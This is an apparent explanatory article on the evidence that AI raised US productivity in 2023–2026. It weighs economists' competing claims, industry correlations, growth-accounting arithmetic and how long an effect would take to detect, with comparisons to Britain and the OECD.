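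The adjustment seems to matter for recent years. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Heavier use can't raise productivity for long, because machines and people can only work so hard. Investment can, and some of it went on AI, but any gain from that spending would count as capital deepening (more capital per worker) rather than greater efficiency.

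### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped develop the J-curve theory, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had finally appeared. He relied on a revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Output had kept growing, so each hour of work must have produced more than statisticians had thought. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown 2.7% in 2025.

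The missing jobs account for only a little of that growth. The revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of about 160 million:

403,000 ÷ 160 million ≈ 0.25%

If hours fell in proportion, productivity growth during 2025 was about a quarter of a percentage point higher than in the old figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the same kind of correction in March. It lowered hours in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth in 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%.

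Brynjolfsson's 2.7% now looks somewhat high. The bureau estimates that productivity grew 2.2% between the annual averages for 2024 and 2025. It first put growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 at 2.8%, then lowered that to 2.5% after revising the fourth quarter. All of these figures are well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. It is weaker on whether AI caused the growth. A company that produces as much as before while hiring fewer people may be using AI, but it may also have bought other machinery or found that it hired too many people in 2022.

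Alex Imas, the economist whose review of workplace studies appears earlier, also changed position in March. Imas had written that gains from AI were not yet appearing in the national figures, but now thinks the upward revision shows signs of them. Imas and Brynjolfsson were both responding to the same revision, so their views are not independent evidence.

Jason Furman, the former White House adviser, makes a more modest claim. In July 2026 he told Feng that AI had probably helped, though it need not be the main cause, and might have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019. He divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have nothing to sell from it yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not really begun. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a lot.

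These numbers fit together fairly well. If the successful tenth produced a tenth of output, and the losses elsewhere were small, an average gain of 5% at those firms would be enough:

0.10 × 5% = 0.5%

The most striking figures are for the information sector, which includes software, publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Real output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Growth there has long been faster than in the whole economy, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010, but the gap has widened.

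It employs only 1.8% of workers, though it produces a larger share of output. If that share is about 6%, growth 6 points above its long-run average would add:

0.06 × 6 ≈ 0.4 percentage points to national growth

That is a large amount from one sector, but part of it may come from new data centres, which need few staff, rather than from better use of AI. The calculation also covers only one year and uses output per worker, which is less precise than output per hour. The St. Louis Fed says only that it "seems possible" these are early gains from AI.

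### The case for other causes

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that the effects of AI on national productivity are small so far, and that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated the diffusion" of generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects later, as firms learn to use it.

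Timing is the strongest part of this case. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Productivity still grew 2.0% that year and 3.0% the next, the best year since the pandemic. If firms using AI produced a tenth of output in 2024, they would have had to raise their productivity by 15% that year to explain growth 1.5 points above the old average. Studies of whole firms have not found gains that large.

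Workers' own estimates give a rough upper limit. In August 2025 they implied a total gain from generative AI of 1.3%. Labour productivity grew by a total of 7.2% from 2023 to 2025, or 2.7 points more than it would have at the old rate of 1.5% a year. On the workers' figures, AI explains about half of the difference:

1.3 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.5

Furman's 0.5 points would explain a little under a fifth. If only a quarter of the workers' reported gain reached output that somebody paid for, as in the earlier example, AI would explain about a tenth. The true gain could be higher than the workers' estimate, because people may overlook some gains. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates may instead be too high, because they assume people use all the time they save productively.

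Something else must then explain at least half. One candidate is the pandemic, which pushed firms to sell online, hold meetings by video and replace old software. Millions of workers also changed jobs in 2021 and 2022, many of them for better-paid work, and Americans founded unusually many companies. These changes could raise productivity for several years, but they happened at around the same time, and no one has established how much each contributed.

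Research and development (R&D) is another candidate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts it as capital, and its contribution to capital growth rose from 0.5 percentage points in 2019 to 0.8 in 2023. The contribution of computers, communications gear and other information-processing equipment fell for the second year running in 2024, to 0.3 points, so a sudden increase in AI servers probably doesn't explain why 2024 was such a good year.

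Detailed TFP figures for 2024 do not clearly show an effect of AI either. TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries. Retail and agriculture led, though few shops use AI and most farm work is physical. TFP added 0.3 percentage points more to annual output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, mainly because of professional and technical services, which use AI heavily. That could be an early effect of AI, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

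In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, found no evidence that AI had affected the profit margins or earnings forecasts of S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms, Fortune reported. The lack of an effect on margins does not rule out a productivity gain, because competition can lead firms to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices.

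### Did the slower figures change anyone's mind?

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, took the weak start to 2026 as confirmation that there was no "AI miracle". Mihov told Feng in July that TFP growth had turned negative, so firms were producing less with the same equipment and workers. Growth accounting shows where such a result could come from. In 2025 more capital per hour added 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, and a more skilled workforce added 0.4. If both added as much in early 2026, when the bureau's estimate of annualised growth for the first quarter stood at 0.3%, TFP growth was:

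0.3 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −1.0%

The same calculation with the latest four-quarter growth rate gives 2.4 − 1.3 = 1.1%, which is close to the average since 2019. Mihov's conclusion therefore fits one bad quarter but not the full year.

Mihov also says that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, but in the official figures TFP accounts for half of the 3.0% growth in 2024. An adjustment for utilisation might explain the difference.

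Furman, speaking in the same month with the same figures available, remained optimistic. Furman argued that firms had room to gain even if the models never improved again, because they were using only a small part of what the models could already do. Carollo and colleagues had finished most of their analysis in June. Brynjolfsson and Slok made their arguments in February, when the latest full quarter of data was the exceptionally strong third quarter of 2025. Much of the published debate therefore predates both the slowdown and the rebound.

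The rebound may not be strong evidence of an AI effect either. Nonfarm payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. GDP growth had been as low as 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Because firms adjust their staff slowly, productivity swings when output swings this much.

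Central bankers have to set interest rates before the answer is clear. If AI lets firms produce more per hour, they can pay higher wages without raising prices, and the Federal Reserve has less reason to keep rates high. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in the third quarter, which fits that view. Reuters reported that investors still expected the Fed to raise its main rate to between 4% and 4.25% in December. Mihov thinks it would be reckless to cut rates in the hope of gains that have not arrived.

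### What the industry data show

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) tested this in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. They combined the Chicago Fed's quarterly estimates of output per hour by industry with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

Industries with more AI users did grow faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. The line that best fits the data is:

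annual productivity growth = 0.80 + 0.20 × adoption rate

On the fitted line, an industry where 5% of firms use AI would grow 1.8% a year, and one where 25% do would grow 5.8%. The relationship is statistically significant, but industries lie far from the line, and differences in adoption account for 19% of the variation in growth.

Çakır Melek and Miller then asked whether AI use explains which industries raised national productivity growth above its pace in the 2010s. They found almost no link here, with adoption accounting for about 3% of the variation. One reason is that an industry's effect on national growth depends on its size. If an industry produces 10% of output and its productivity growth rises by 2 percentage points, it adds 0.2 points to national growth. An industry that produces 1% of output adds only 0.1 points, even if its productivity growth rises by 10. Manufacturing's contribution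 rose by more than the information sector's, though AI use is less common in manufacturing.

The gains were also concentrated in a few industries. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth, from lowest to highest, and added up the contributions in that order. The total stayed below zero until they had included industries that produce about 64% of value added, so the remaining 36% accounted for all of the net growth. That growth was 2.5% a year, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s.

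The four industries that contributed most to the productivity gains were retail, information, professional services, and real estate and rental. An early stage of AI adoption would concentrate gains in a few industries, since a few always adopt a technology first. But these four also led in the 2010s, before chatbots were widely used, and two of them are not heavy users of AI.

The choice of dates probably makes the recent period look better than it was. The period starts in the third quarter of 2022, when productivity had just fallen, so some of the growth may have been a recovery. It ends in the second quarter of 2025, which was unusually strong.

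### Why a correlation across industries does not establish cause

The fitted line is too steep for AI to be the whole explanation. If AI use caused the entire difference, an industry where every firm used it would grow 20 percentage points a year faster than one where no firm did. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so AI users' share of output may be twice their share of firms. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of about 10 points every year, whereas the study of European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues found a total gain of about 4%.

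Software companies illustrate what may be happening. Their output per hour was rising quickly long before 2022, partly because software improves quickly and costs almost nothing to copy. They were also among the first to use AI, because their staff write code and like new tools. They would therefore be at the top right of the chart even without any effect from AI. Causation can also run the other way, as Çakır Melek and Miller point out, since a fast-growing firm has money to spend on AI.

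Comparing changes in growth deals with some of this. Using the St. Louis Fed's figures, with the average since 2010 as the starting point:

(13.7 − 7.7) − (2.2 − 1.2) = 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 percentage points

Productivity growth in the information sector rose by 5 percentage points more than in the whole economy. This comparison accounts for the sector's permanently faster growth, but not for anything else that changed at the same time. Technology companies cut many jobs after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and the data-centre boom raised their sales. Either change could have produced the 5-point difference.

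A better design would sort industries by their exposure to AI, which researchers can estimate from job descriptions and which does not rise just because a firm had a good year. If AI is raising productivity, the exposed industries should grow no faster than usual before late 2022 and faster than other industries afterwards, and their lead should widen as the tools improve. If they were already pulling ahead in 2019, something other than AI is contributing. Remote work and higher interest rates could also distort the comparison, because the most exposed jobs are office jobs and both changes affected offices differently from factories.

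### How long would it take to detect an effect?

Annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 percentage points. An average over several years is more reliable, because good and bad years partly cancel. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is:

1.3 ÷ √(number of years)

By convention, researchers take a change seriously when it is at least two standard errors from zero. The wait is then:

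number of years = (2 × 1.3 ÷ lasting rise in growth)²

This gives 2.6², or about 7 years, for a rise of 1 percentage point and about 75 years for a rise of 0.3 points. These waits assume that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The last column of the table instead uses an estimate of that rate from the 12 years before 2020, when chance also affected growth.

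| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years to detect, normal rate known | Years to detect, normal rate estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| 1 point | 7 | 15 |
| 0.5 points | 27 | never |
| 0.3 points | 75 | never |

"Never" means that the uncertainty about past productivity growth is by itself larger than the effect, so no amount of new data helps. Using more years from before 2020 would narrow that uncertainty, but productivity grew at very different rates in the 1960s, 1980s and 1990s, so it isn't obvious which years count as normal.

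The waits are also too short for another reason. After 7 years, a true rise of 1 point has only an even chance of passing the test, because random errors are as likely to lower the measured rise as to increase it. An 80% chance takes about 14 years. On the other hand, the formula treats each year's error as independent. When firms underuse their staff one year and recover the next, the two errors cancel, and averages become reliable sooner than the formula implies.

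Productivity growth averaged 2.4% from 2023 to 2025, 0.9 percentage points above the rate of the previous cycle. With three years of data, the standard error is 1.3 ÷ √3 = 0.75 points, so the increase is only 1.2 standard errors. Three such years could easily happen by chance, but a real acceleration would look the same.

Industry data shorten the wait because they show where the gain is. Suppose AI raises national growth by 0.3 points and the entire gain comes from industries that produce a fifth of output. Those industries must then grow 1.5 points faster than the rest:

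0.3 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5

Suppose also that there are 60 industries of equal size, 12 of them exposed, and that each one's growth varies by 4 points from year to year for its own reasons. The standard error of the difference between the two groups in one year is:

4 × √(1/12 + 1/48) ≈ 1.3 points

That is about the same as for the national figure, but the effect is five times as large. The time needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so it falls by a factor of 25, from 75 years to 3. The comparison also cancels out recessions and other shocks that hit every industry equally.

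Firm data can show an effect sooner still. A single firm's productivity might vary by 20 points a year, but with 5,000 firms that use AI and 5,000 similar ones that do not, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.4 points. A 1.5-point difference would stand out within a year. With that many firms, the main difficulty is showing that the two groups were similar before one of them adopted AI, rather than ruling out chance.

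These comparisons measure only how much one group gains relative to another. The gap between groups overstates the national gain if AI users take customers from rivals, whose productivity then falls, and understates it if cheaper software helps every industry. Industry data also arrive late. The Kansas City study, published in February 2026, used data only through the second quarter of 2025, before the use of AI agents rose sharply.

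### Britain and the wider OECD

British output per hour rose 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics, slightly more than in the United States. The office has changed how it measures hours, which may explain some of the rise. If the rise is real, it would be a remarkable improvement for a country whose productivity has grown slowly since the 2008 financial crisis.

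The old figures relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks households about their work. In October 2023, the Office for National Statistics temporarily stopped publishing its main estimates from the survey because so few people were answering. Productivity here is output divided by hours worked, so an error in hours causes an error in productivity. If output grows 1.5% and measured hours grow 0.5%, output per hour rises about 1%. If a better method shows that hours fell 1%, the rise becomes about 2.5%, even though only the measurement has changed. The new figure may well be more accurate, but it isn't comparable with growth rates from the old method.

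The British figure also differs from the US headline figure in including government. British firms are somewhat less likely than American ones to use AI, and they expect less from it. Similar growth in the two countries therefore gives little support to the idea that AI explains America's recent performance, unless British firms are gaining more from AI than they report.

Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, labour productivity grew only about 0.6% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. It fell by almost 1% in the euro area and rose 2.0% in US nonfarm business. This gap of about 3 percentage points was several times any plausible effect of AI at the time, and firms in both places could buy much the same AI tools. But European firms were paying far more for energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and many kept their staff as orders weakened, which lowers output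 per hour.
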